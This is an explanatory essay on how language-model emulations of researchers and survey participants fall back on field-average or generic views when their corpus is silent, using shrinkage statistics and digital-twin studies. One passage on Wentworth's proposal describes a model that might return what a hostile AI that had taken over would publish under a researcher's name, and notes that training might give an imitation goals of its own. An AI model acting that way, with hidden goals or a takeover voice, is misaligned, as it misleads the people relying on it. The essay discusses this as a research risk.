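# How emulated researchers fall back on consensus views when personal data runs out

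## What an emulated researcher is and where its answers come from

An emulated researcher is a language model set up to answer questions and work as a particular researcher would. The builder gives the model that person's papers, posts, letters and interviews, and the model writes in the first person as if it were them. Some writers on AI safety hope to have many such models work at once on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Below, the *emulation* is the model, the *original* is the real person, and the *corpus* is everything by or about the original that goes into the model.

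In 2024 Sankalpa Ghose released an emulation of Peter Singer, a moral philosopher who has written about the treatment of animals since the 1970s. The emulation is a chatbot that draws on Singer's writings and interview transcripts. That December another philosopher, Matti Häyry, asked it whether researchers should stop experimenting on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, or at least submit to strict ethical scrutiny, given that the worm meets some scientific criteria for sentience. *Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025) prints the exchange. The chatbot called the question complex, recommended some scrutiny, and appealed to the precautionary principle, the rule that one should err on the side of caution when harm is uncertain.

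Singer then read the interview and found nothing badly wrong. But the chatbot's use of the precautionary principle puzzled him, because he thinks a utilitarian should not treat it as a principle in its own right. He would also have said more clearly that an animal with a few hundred neurons probably feels no pain. The chatbot's answer was closer to what a cautious ethics committee might write than to Singer's own view.

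This case is ambiguous because Ghose and colleagues do not report whether the chatbot's library held anything by Singer on roundworms, and because Ghose had instructed it to be friendly, which would blunt its opinions on any subject. For a clearer case, suppose a researcher has published four hundred pages on the internal workings of neural networks and nothing on whether governments should license AI developers. If you ask her emulation about licensing, it will still produce a fluent answer under her name. A *silent topic* is a question on which the corpus contains no statement by the original researcher. The *default* is the view the emulation gives instead, which could be a population average, a stereotype, the consensus of her field or the chatbot's own opinion.

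### What the model knows before it meets the person

Developers build a language model in two stages, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, describe in *The Persona Selection Model*. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. It gives each possible next token a probability. To continue a speech by Barack Obama well, the model needs a grasp of grammar and also some representation of how Obama thinks and talks. To continue a forum argument, it needs a representation of each participant. Marks and colleagues call these learned characters personas.

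*Post-training* turns this raw text predictor into a chatbot. Developers feed it dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues argue that this mostly refines the Assistant and leaves the general predictor in place underneath, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If it is roughly right, an emulation that runs on a chatbot has at least two defaults to fall back on, the typical person who writes about a subject and the Assistant.

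Let P(answer | question) be the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers before it has any information about the person. This is the *prior*. The emulation instead uses P(answer | question, corpus), which can be very different from the prior if the corpus contains the person's own answer. If nothing in the corpus bears on the question, adding it should change nothing, and the emulation gives the prior's answer in the first person.

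Most topics a researcher hasn't written about lie somewhere in between. Singer's utilitarianism bears on roundworms whether or not he ever mentioned them, and a good reader of his books could work out part of his view. One would then expect the emulation to move part of the way from the prior toward the original, and less far when the evidence is weaker. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, which means pulling an estimate for one individual toward the group average, more strongly when they know less about that individual.

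### Three ways to fit a model to a person

The simplest method is to put the corpus into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. *Sideloading* (Turchin, 2024) describes an emulation that Alexey Turchin, who writes on digital immortality, made of himself this way. He had compiled about 300,000 tokens of facts about himself and another 800,000 of memories, mostly diaries. Several of the models he tried accepted only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, so he had to shorten the facts and leave out the diaries. Newer models accept millions of tokens, enough for most researchers' collected works.

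But room isn't the only limit. The essayist Gwern, in *Guardian Angels* (2026), argues that a prompt mostly helps a model locate an answer it learned in pre-training, rather than teaching it a new one. On this view, the corpus can lead the model to a position it has already met in other people's writing, but not to one that the person being emulated would hold and nobody has written down. This probably understates what current models can do, since they can reason from principles they find in a prompt. It does explain why adding more text on other subjects may help less than one would hope.

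A second method, retrieval, keeps the corpus in a searchable store. A program finds the passages that best match each question and adds them to the prompt. Singer's chatbot works this way. When the corpus doesn't cover a topic, the search can return only the nearest available passage, perhaps one about fish or farm animals in the roundworm case, and the model has to work out the rest of the answer itself. *MirrorMind* (2025), a system for imitating scientists, responds to a related complaint that ordinary retrieval answers questions about a scientist's work but doesn't capture the scientist's taste. It adds two layers of memory, a narrative of how the scientist's thinking developed and a profile of their style and preferences. These could well help a model extrapolate, but they summarize the same corpus and contain no new evidence about subjects on which the scientist never wrote.

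*Fine-tuning* goes further and changes the model's weights by continuing its training on one person's writing or answers. The corpus's influence then no longer depends on which passages are in the prompt. But on a topic the corpus doesn't cover, the answer still depends on how changes learned from other subjects spread to that topic, and the model's knowledge of it came almost entirely from pre-training. Turchin chose prompts over fine-tuning for practical reasons. Fine-tuning needs specially prepared data, is expensive to redo after each correction, and companies often did not offer it for their best models until a year or two after release.

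### The proposal to emulate alignment researchers

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, took up the idea in 2022, asking what would happen if we "just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers" and let them solve the problem. He thought it easily the best of what he called the dumb alignment ideas. The simulated researchers would do no worse than the real ones would have done, and they might do better, since they could run faster than real time. Imitation is also a simple thing to train for, and a faithful imitation has roughly the goals of the person it imitates. (He set aside the worry that training might give the model other goals of its own.)

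His objection begins with the difference between simulating a person and predicting that person's text. A brain scan running in a virtual office would be a simulation. In practice, people can ask a language model to predict, say, a Wentworth post from 2050. Such a post is useful only if it contains something nobody has yet worked out, so the model must generalize far beyond existing writing. Wentworth concedes that he might spend decades repeating himself, which would make the post easy to predict but leave no reason to ask for it.

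Wentworth also saw a danger in a model that generalizes too well. It might predict that a hostile AI will have taken over by 2050, and return what that AI would publish under Wentworth's name. Prompts cannot easily rule this out, because a prompt only selects among continuations that the model rates as likely in the actual world and does not move the researcher into a safer one. Useful output therefore requires generalizing far enough but not too far, and Wentworth did not know how wide that range is, or whether it is wide enough to be useful. He advised asking for work from the very near future first. He also thought that imitation can improve humanity's odds only by a limited amount. If the chance of surviving advanced AI were 1 in 32, we would need to double it five times, and each doubling would take the model further from familiar conditions.

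Most of that post concerns generalizing too far, whereas falling back on consensus would be generalizing too little. When the corpus doesn't support an answer, a language model still produces probable text, and the most probable text for an alignment researcher is likely to resemble what many of them have already written.

Later versions of the proposal were often less cautious. "MIRI as a Service", an idea from the forum LessWrong, was named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Since uploading the institute's staff and running thousands of fast copies was out of reach, it proposed a language model fine-tuned on everything from Yudkowsky's tweets to the leading papers, available at any hour. In 2025 *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky* called for teams of hundreds of virtual researchers, arguing that a strong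 model given a person's writings and a clever prompt already starts to think like that person. One reader replied that he often asked models to comment on his drafts as Yudkowsky, but their answers lacked the extreme and unique insight he often got from the real one.

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth (2025) proposes something much closer to a real upload. He would train a model from scratch to predict one person's actions, at first using recordings from that person's brain and body, then using older and older recordings to make the task harder. He suggests that people who could run such models of themselves might do alignment research a hundred times faster. He warns against fine-tuning a large existing model, mainly for safety, because a model trained from scratch is less likely to start out much smarter than the person it copies. In the discussion below the post,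 he adds that a fine-tuned model is unlikely to generalize properly, and a prompted one even less likely. A model trained from scratch on one person would at least have no other authors' writing to fall back on. It would still need some basis for answering new questions, and Wyeth regards generalization as the main unsolved part of his plan.

Compared with these plans, the reported attempts are modest. After about a month of work on his self-emulation, Turchin estimated that it got 70% of facts about his life right and captured 20% of his style and personality, while its ability to produce valuable new ideas was near zero. When he asked for an interesting tweet, it usually wrote something banal. These are one man's ratings of his own replica, which ran on 2024 models, and newer models may well do better. Still, he rated the emulation highest where the corpus contained the answer and lowest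 where it had to go beyond it.

Emulated researchers will normally face questions that their corpus doesn't answer. If the original had already solved a problem, one could read the paper. An emulation is worth building for problems the original has not reached, and a single such project raises many smaller questions that no publication settles, such as which experiment to run next or when to give up on an approach. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore test emulated researchers on each one's most recent topic, after giving the model only papers on earlier topics. Some more modest uses depend less on going beyond the corpus. In *Virtual Comments* (2024), Gwern proposed simulating the predictable comments that Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Gwern himself would make on unpublished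 drafts, so that an author could address the obvious criticisms in advance.

### Wrong style, wrong facts and borrowed views

Emulations fail in several ways, and people who judge them tend to confuse these. Failures of style are the most visible, but they don't show whether an emulation's opinions are accurate. Singer told Ghose (2025), in *Is that what I think like?*, that an early version of the chatbot was accurate about his views but wrote less directly than he does and used the word "delves", which he dislikes and never uses. Ghose responded by adding new writing rules. Even people who know Singer disagree about the chatbot's tone. Häyry found it less confrontational than Singer, while Warburton, in *Everyday Philosophy*, found it more hectoring.

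An emulation can also get facts about the person wrong. Gwern imagines a simulated comment in which "Gwern" dismisses a new idea because he has tried it a hundred times and it never worked. The comment would be very persuasive if it were true, but the model cannot check whether it is. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026) describes an emulation of a dead Russian researcher, built partly from 432 pages of his academic writing. A close friend praised its style and slang, but it often forgot things and kept returning to his unfinished PhD. Builders can correct many factual mistakes by checking them against records and adding the missing facts.

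The failure that matters here is an emulation presenting a generic view as the original's own. This can happen even when the style and every biographical detail are right, and if the researcher left no record on the topic, there is nothing to check the answer against. Singer could object to the roundworm answer because someone showed it to him. Even then, Häyry (2025), in *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, wondered whether the chatbot might be right and Singer's published work might point toward more precaution than Singer now accepts. Singer (2025), in *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, replied that he can always say his past writings were mistaken and explain why, an advantage he has only while he is alive. The natural standard for an emulation meant to stand in for a working researcher is the answer the original would give after thinking the question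 through.

You can rarely tell from a single answer whether it is personal or generic. Surveys make the difference measurable because many people answer the same questions, so much of the evidence comes from *digital twins*, emulations of survey participants built from their earlier answers or interviews. The average human answer to a question is its *item mean*, and one person's difference from that average is their *deviation*. The stable part of a person's average deviation across questions is the *person signal*, such as a tendency to give higher ratings than other people do. The part that is stable but specific to one question is the *person-by-item signal*. A twin could learn that someone is generally a harsh rater and still miss the one subject on which they are unusually generous. Research judgment seems more like the person-by-item signal, because you can know that a researcher is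 contrarian without knowing which part of the consensus she would reject.

A generic answer does no harm when the real researcher happens to agree with it. If Singer had held the typical bioethicist's view of roundworms, his chatbot would have been right without any information about him. Generic answers misrepresent a researcher's *heterodox views*, the considered positions that most of the field rejects or ignores. Those views are often the reason to emulate that researcher instead of asking an ordinary chatbot.

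## Shrinkage toward a group average as a model of the fallback

Suppose a researcher disagrees with her field on a subject she has written about, and her emulation is asked about a subject she has never written about. How much of her disagreement should carry over? For views that fit on a numerical scale, statistics gives an exact answer. This answer describes an ideal emulation that uses all of its evidence, so real emulations can be judged against it.

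### Estimating a view from a few statements

The scale runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means complete agreement with some claim. The field's average view is μ, and τ is the standard deviation of views across researchers, roughly how far a typical researcher is from the average. The corpus contains n statements by the original researcher on this topic. Each is an imperfect guide to her real view, because she hedges in papers and exaggerates in blog posts. These errors have standard deviation σ, and the average of her statements is ȳ.

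Knowing only her field, one would guess μ, with a variance (the standard deviation squared) of τ². Going only by her statements, one would guess ȳ, with a variance of σ²/n if the noise in each statement is independent. If views and noise both follow normal distributions, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error weights each guess by one divided by its variance. This simplifies to

estimate = μ + w(ȳ − μ), where w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²).

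The weight w is the fraction of her apparent disagreement that is kept in the estimate. It approaches 1 as she makes more statements, or clearer ones. It is small if the field is nearly unanimous, because an odd statement is then more likely to be noise. With no statements, w is 0 and the estimate is the field average. The remaining variance is τ²(1 − w).

Suppose the topic is whether inspecting a network's internals will be enough to catch a deceptive AI. In this invented example, the field average is 60, but our researcher is a sceptic whose four statements average 20. With τ = 20 and σ = 10, w is 1,600/1,700, or 0.94, and the estimate of her view is about 22. The remaining standard deviation is about 5 points, so four statements are enough to estimate her view fairly well.

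### Carrying the estimate to a silent topic

Her emulation is now asked whether governments should license AI developers, and the corpus contains nothing she wrote on that. The field average is 40, and the spread is again 20. How much her other writing helps depends on ρ, the correlation between researchers' deviations from the field average on the two topics. If ρ is 0.3, researchers who are sceptical about inspection tend to be slightly less supportive of licensing than their colleagues.

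A researcher who deviates by d on inspection deviates on average by ρd on licensing. The best estimate of d is w(ȳ − μ), so her expected deviation on licensing is ρw(ȳ − μ). Even if d were known exactly, the variance would be τ²(1 − ρ²). Uncertainty about d adds ρ²τ²(1 − w), for a total of τ²(1 − ρ²w). In the example, the licensing estimate is 40 − 0.3 × 0.94 × 40, or about 28.7, with a standard deviation of 19.1, compared with 20 if there were no information about her.

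The next table shows what happens with fewer or more statements on inspection, if they always average 20.

| Statements on inspection | w | Estimate for inspection | Remaining standard deviation | Estimate for licensing | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 28 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 22.4 | 4.9 | 28.7 | 19.1 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 20.6 | 2.5 | 28.2 | 19.1 |

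More writing on inspection soon stops improving the estimate of her view on licensing. It can only settle her view on inspection, which weakly predicts her view on licensing. Halving the uncertainty about licensing would require a ρ of about 0.9.

Writing on many different topics helps more, but only up to a limit. Suppose every pair of topics correlates at 0.3, as it would if a person signal shared by all topics accounted for 30% of the variance in people's deviations and person-by-item signals accounted for the other 70%. Knowing her views on ten other topics perfectly would then leave a standard deviation of 17.4 on licensing, and knowing them on every other topic would leave 16.7. Real topics don't all correlate equally, so a builder who can interview the original should ask about those closest to the likely gaps.

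The result looks worse if we start from researchers with heterodox views. If their real view on licensing is 40 points below the field average and ρ is 0.3, they are on average only 12 points below it on inspection. The ideal emulation would lower its licensing estimate by 0.28 of those 12 points, so on average it would move 3.4 points toward their real view and miss by about 37.

### Lower total error, at the expense of unusual people

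Shrinkage can reduce error even without assuming that views follow a normal distribution with a known average and spread. In *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, Stein (1956) studied how to estimate several unrelated quantities from one noisy measurement of each, with the lowest total squared error. The obvious guess for each quantity is its own measurement. Stein proved that with three or more quantities, another method has a lower expected total error, whatever the true values are.

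James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, then gave an explicit formula, which multiplies every measurement by 1 − (p − 2)/S. Here p is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared measurements, in units that make the noise variance 1. The formula shrinks the measurements heavily when S is small, because a small S suggests that the true values lie close to zero, and barely changes them when S is large. The expected total error is 2 if all the true values are zero, and it rises toward p, the error of the obvious method, as they move away from zero. The same approach can shrink the measurements toward any other fixed point or, with four or more quantities, toward their own average.

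Shrinkage works because researchers whose statements average 20, in a field centred on 60, have real views that average more than 20. Some of them really are at 20. Others are at 30 and happened to write strongly, and they outnumber those who are at 10 and happened to write mildly. Stigler (1990), in *A Galtonian Perspective on Shrinkage Estimators*, explains this in terms of regression. The obvious method uses the line that predicts measurements from true values, but the task is to predict true values from measurements. He notes that Truman Kelley, who worked on educational testing, was already shrinking test scores toward the group average in 1923.

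The best-known demonstration comes from *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. Efron and Morris (1975) used 18 baseball players' first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their batting averages (the share of attempts that produce a hit) for the rest of it. Using each player's own average gave a total squared error of 17.56 on the paper's transformed scale. Shrinking every average about four-fifths of the way to the group average cut the error to 5.01 and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players. Thurman Munson started at .178, mostly through bad luck. Shrinkage raised his prediction to .244, and he hit .316 for the rest of the season.

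Efron and Morris had deliberately included one exceptional hitter, Roberto Clemente, whose ability was clear from earlier seasons. He started at .400, and shrinkage lowered this to .290. He hit .346 over the rest of the season, so the shrunken estimate was slightly less accurate than his starting average. Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* has a clearer case, a simulation with ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Over a thousand runs, shrinkage lowered the average squared error for each of the nine and nearly doubled it for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04. The total error still fell, from 10.12 to 8.13.

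Stein anticipated this. He pointed out that if you care about only one of the quantities, measuring the others can't make it easier to estimate, so a lower total error has to come with higher errors for some quantities. In the worst case, where one of p quantities is far from all the rest, its expected error can be about p/4 times what it would be without shrinkage, or 25 times for a hundred quantities. For some purposes, he wrote, "this extreme concentration of the error in one component may be intolerable."

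Shrinkage toward the field average harms unusual researchers mostly on topics where they have made no statements. For someone whose true deviation from that average is δ, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is (1 − w)²δ² + w²σ²/n, compared with σ²/n for their own average. In the inspection example, shrinkage reduces the expected squared error for everyone within about 29 points of the field average, or roughly 85% of researchers, and raises it only slightly for the rest. For someone 40 points away, it rises from 25 to 27.7. With no statements, the same person's squared error is 1,600, four times the average for the field.

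Statisticians can partly remedy this by limiting how far shrinkage moves an estimate from a person's own data. A version that Efron and Morris tried kept 80% of the expected reduction in error and put Clemente at .351, very close to his true average. But this doesn't help on topics where a person has left no data, because there is no personal estimate to stay close to.

The estimate also depends on which group it is shrunk toward. Efron's chapter describes a potential kidney donor aged 55 and a sample of 157 healthy volunteers, in which kidney function declines with age. The only 55-year-old volunteer scored −0.01, while a line fitted to all the data gives −1.46 at that age. Most statisticians would use the line, because it draws on everyone's data while still accounting for the donor's age. An ideal emulation would similarly shrink toward the views of researchers with the original's training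 and commitments instead of the whole field's. This can help a lot if such researchers exist and agree with each other.

### How much variety good predictions should show

Estimates that shrink vary less than the people they describe. The right amount of variety follows from a short argument. Let p be the best estimate of each researcher's real view θ. The error, θ − p, must be uncorrelated with p, since otherwise one could use the correlation to improve p. It follows that the covariance of p and θ equals the variance of p. The correlation r is this covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

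r = variance of p / (SD of p × SD of θ) = SD of p / SD of θ.

If an optimal predictor's estimates correlate r with the truth, they therefore have r times the true spread. Researchers' real views on licensing have a standard deviation of 20 points, and r is ρ√w, or 0.29, so the ideal estimates have a standard deviation of 5.8 points. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) measured an average correlation of about 0.2 between digital twins and their humans. At that correlation, optimal twins would show only a fifth of the human spread. So emulations are not necessarily flawed if they resemble each other more than their originals do.

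Our sceptic's emulation might give any of three answers on licensing. An answer of 29 is *justified shrinkage*. It would still be justified if her actual position turned out to be 5, because her position on inspection doesn't support a stronger answer. An answer of 38 is *excessive shrinkage*. It leans the right way but uses less than a fifth of the available evidence. An emulation could make this mistake by underestimating how much researchers disagree. If it took τ to be 5 instead of 20, then even on inspection, where it has four statements from her, w would fall to 0.5 and it would put her at 40 instead of 22.

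Her record points to an answer below the field average of 40, so shrinkage toward that average cannot produce an answer of 55. The emulation must have some other default, such as the chatbot's own opinion or a stereotype that sceptics about technical safety want more regulation.

These judgments are about how an emulation uses its evidence, and learning the original's real view doesn't settle them. Given her record, there is about a 28% chance that our sceptic is really above the field average on licensing, in which case the justified answer was on the wrong side of the average. Across all researchers in the example, the ideal estimate is on the wrong side 41% of the time.

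With many researchers, though, one can fit a line that uses estimated deviations to predict real ones. Its slope is the correlation r divided by the ratio of the estimates' spread to the true spread. Justified shrinkage gives a slope of 1. A slope of 2 means the estimated deviations are too small, and the builder can fix this by doubling each one. A slope between 0 and 1 means they are too large. If the slope is near zero, their directions are more or less random and no rescaling will make them informative.

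### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Nobody programs the shrinkage formulas into a language model, but *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to expect it to do something similar. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, after reading that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

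Their explanation is that every training document has a hidden concept behind it, such as "biography", that shapes the whole text. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out the concept from the words so far. It treats a prompt in the same way, and its prediction is an average over all the concepts that the prompt might come from:

P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt).

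This is Bayesian inference, because each concept's probability depends on both how common it was in training and how well it fits the prompt. Xie and colleagues proved that if the examples distinguish the right concept clearly enough from the wrong ones, the probability of the wrong ones falls exponentially as examples accumulate, and the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one.

Xie and colleagues' account becomes a theory of emulation if we replace "concept" with "author", an extension they don't make themselves. The model infers from the corpus which kinds of author might have written it, and its answer is an average over them. Suppose two kinds of author write identically about inspection but disagree about licensing. A corpus on inspection fits both equally well, however long it is, so it doesn't change the odds between them. If 80% of the authors who write like our researcher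 favour licensing, her emulation will favour it with 80% probability. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the test question is of the same kind as the examples.

Xie and colleagues also trained small models on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When all the training documents came from a single concept, examples made no difference. Likewise, in the formula for w, τ is 0 when a field has no disagreement, so no statement can move the estimate. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training. The proof likewise assumes that the right concept is among those the model has learned.

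For an emulation, this last failure would be the most serious, and it fits Gwern's view that a prompt mostly locates what a model has already learned. If a model had not seen a researcher's combination of views in training, it would presumably fall back on a similar one it had learned. But the experiments used tiny models and artificial languages, and Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might reach some new concepts by recombining parts of familiar ones.

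Researchers disagree about how far the theory applies to real models. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that trained models can approximate exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, citing tests of small models by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, but objects that the original proof does not extend to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) is more optimistic. It builds a Bayesian account for large practical models and tries to extend it to activation steering, in which developers directly change a model's internal activity.

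### Where language models depart from the ideal

The strict claim that large language models update as Bayesians has done badly in direct tests. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a condition that any Bayesian must meet when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and must predict the next one. If it first makes up results for more patients, its prediction should stay the same on average, because made-up results add no information. On three simple synthetic problems, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the condition in some settings for short runs of made-up data, but their predictions drifted over longer runs.

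Emulated researchers who work alone for long periods would read mostly their own output. An ideal emulation would learn nothing about the original's opinions from it, but one that drifts could move toward or away from the consensus without any new evidence about the person. The models in this test are old, and the problem may be partly fixable. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a way to stabilize a model's predictions so that they satisfy the condition. On question-answering benchmarks, this made the model's stated uncertainty more accurate without making its answers less accurate.

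Models also weigh evidence unevenly. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, had models track quantities that changed over time, such as the odds of a loaded die. The models' updates resembled Bayesian ones, except that older evidence counted for less and the starting assumptions were often poorly calibrated. Some discounting is sensible when the world changes or a researcher changes her mind, but it wastes data when her views have stayed the same. If each of our sceptic's statements counted half as much as the one after it, and the prior kept its full weight, her four statements would count as about 1.9, and w would fall from 0.94 to 0.88.

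*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update more consistently with Bayes' rule. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violate the rule when they update on a prompt.

These results are compatible with the prediction that emulations fall back on a group view, because that prediction doesn't require exact updating. Pre-training rewards a model for assigning each continuation a probability that matches how often authors write it. When the context doesn't identify the author, a model scores best by predicting the mixture of views among the authors who fit the context, so any model that predicts text well must come close to that mixture.

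The μ that a model falls back on is a mixture over texts, not researchers. Ten prolific posters can outweigh a hundred quiet colleagues, so μ may differ from the average that a survey of the field would find. Post-training then shifts μ again. Gwern blames chatbot training for chatbots' failure to write like him even with 100,000 tokens of his writing in the prompt. In shrinkage terms, w is too small even though n is large.

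Another difference is that the formulas produce an average, while an emulation has to give a specific answer. Suppose 70% of the field supports a position, and the original's corpus lowers the probability that she supports it to 55%. A model that always gives the most likely answer will still support the position, so its output will show no effect of the corpus. A model that samples from these probabilities will oppose the position 45% of the time. In the licensing example, sampling would restore the full human spread of 20 points but lower the correlation with the originals' real views from 0.29 to 0.08. Emulations that disagree as realistically as people do may therefore contain very little information about the individuals they imitate.

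The formulas can also be too pessimistic, because a corpus contains reasons as well as positions. Our sceptic might have written that inspection will fail and that somebody outside the companies must therefore hold developers to account. Sceptics in general may support licensing less, but this argument suggests that she would support it more. A reader who follows it should put her well above 40, whereas her position on inspection alone gives 28.7. Mathematically, the argument is just better evidence, because it has a higher correlation with her unstated view. So ρ depends partly on the reader, and will be higher for a model that can work out what a researcher's principles imply than for one that relies only on which opinions tend to go together.

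## How closely digital twins follow the individual

The largest tests of how well real models use their evidence involve digital twins of survey participants. These tests measure how far a model moves from a generic answer toward a particular person's answer.

### Twins of 2,000 Americans

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, describe Twin-2K-500, the dataset behind much of this work. It records how 2,058 people in the United States answered more than 500 questions over four rounds, which took each person about two and a half hours in total. More than half of the questions come from personality tests. The others cover demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, prices and well-known experiments on biased judgement. The fourth round repeated 88 earlier questions to measure how consistently people answer. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*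 (2026), the dataset's basic twins were 71.7% accurate, about 88% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers.

Peng and colleagues, whose paper later appeared in *Science Advances*, gave the twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies and registered in advance the 164 outcomes they would measure, such as willingness to share a particular news article or attitudes to hiring by algorithm. In total, 1,784 took part. Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prompted with one participant's whole record, about 128,000 characters, and it answered the same questions as that participant. The record held no answers to these new questions, so they were mostly silent topics for the twins.

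To score accuracy on each outcome, Peng and colleagues divided the average distance between the human's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. A twin that answers 6 when its human answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. Random answers averaged 0.629, and twins given no personal information averaged 0.734. Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, averaged 0.746. The full record, with nearly 500 more answers about each person, raised the average only to 0.748, a difference that was not statistically significant.

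The full record looks somewhat more useful when judged by correlation, which measures whether people who answer higher than other people have twins that answer higher than other twins. The average correlation across outcomes was 0.197 with the full record, 0.145 with demographics and 0.080 with no personal data. The 0.080 is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model reacted to the differences. The full-record correlation was positive on 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins do pick up something about their humans. But the average correlation is weak, similar to the one between people's height and their intelligence.

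Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, a setting at which a model gives its most probable answer instead of sampling. Giving the model a summary one tenth as long as the full record worked about as well as giving it the record. Some other tests of twins have also found weak correlations. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, cite a median correlation of 0.028 from *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, and averages between 0.08 and 0.29 from a study by Ana Stojanov. Models have improved a lot since most of these tests, and a current one might score higher, but the newer models that Peng and colleagues tried did not beat GPT-4.1.

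### Why a generic answer scores well

An invented example shows how one system can have both an accuracy of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.2. Four researchers rate their agreement with three claims from 1 to 7, and a model predicts the same answers for all of them.

| | Advanced AI could be very dangerous | Inspecting a network's internals will catch deception | Today's safety methods are good enough |
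|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Boris | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Chen | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Dana | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Prediction for everyone | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The prediction is off by two thirds of a point on average, which gives an accuracy of 0.89. It contains no information about any of the four, so it doesn't show which of them are more worried about AI, or that Anna and Boris disagree about inspection. It scores well because it reflects which claims researchers generally accept, and because few people are far from the average on any one claim.

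Correlation can mislead in the same way when it is computed across questions. Anna's three answers correlate 0.94 with the generic prediction and Boris's correlate 0.87, because both agree with the first claim more than with the last. Peng and colleagues point out that the much higher correlation reported for the interview-based agents of Park and colleagues was also computed across questions. To test whether a model distinguishes people, one has to compute the correlation separately for each question, across the people who answered it.

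Accuracy can also barely change when the twins improve. When they predicted how little control people felt they had, adding the full record to the demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became much better at telling who felt more in control, but their predictions were still about as far from each person's actual score as before.

Ahn and colleagues turned the generic prediction into a formal baseline, the item mean, which predicts each participant's answer to a question from the average of other participants' answers. When they reconstructed the original evaluation of the Twin-2K-500 twins, the twins reached 89.0% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. The item mean reached 92.6% without using any information about the individual. In all four public datasets they examined, the item mean outperformed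 the language model by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

This baseline has an advantage over a twin because it uses real people's answers to the question. If nobody has been asked the question before, a model must rely on its own guess at the average answer. In Peng and colleagues' studies, that guess alone scored slightly lower than the full twins. The comparison therefore doesn't show that twins are useless in practice, but it does show that a high accuracy score is no evidence that an emulation captures what is distinctive about the person. The same would apply to an emulated researcher who gets most questions "right" in a field where most people agree.

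The twins' predictions contained a little information about the individual. Ahn and colleagues subtracted the item mean from both the human answers and the predictions, then squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations. In Peng and colleagues' data, the twins accounted for 4.4% of the variance in people's deviations. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each twin's predictions to another participant, repeating this 10,000 times, the figure never rose above 0.04%.

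### How much of a view is specific to the question

Erratic answers don't fully explain the twins' low share, because most of the variance they missed was stable. Ahn and colleagues could measure this because participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Using 49 of these questions, they found that 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations was stable and the other 38.8% was noise that changed between the two occasions. The twins accounted for 5.3% of the variance.

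Of the 61.2 points, only 6.4 were person signal and the other 54.8 were person-by-item signal, so people's lasting differences from the average were mostly specific to particular questions. The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. The person-by-item signal is quite predictable from people's own earlier answers to the same questions, which recovered 58% of it, but the twins never saw those answers.

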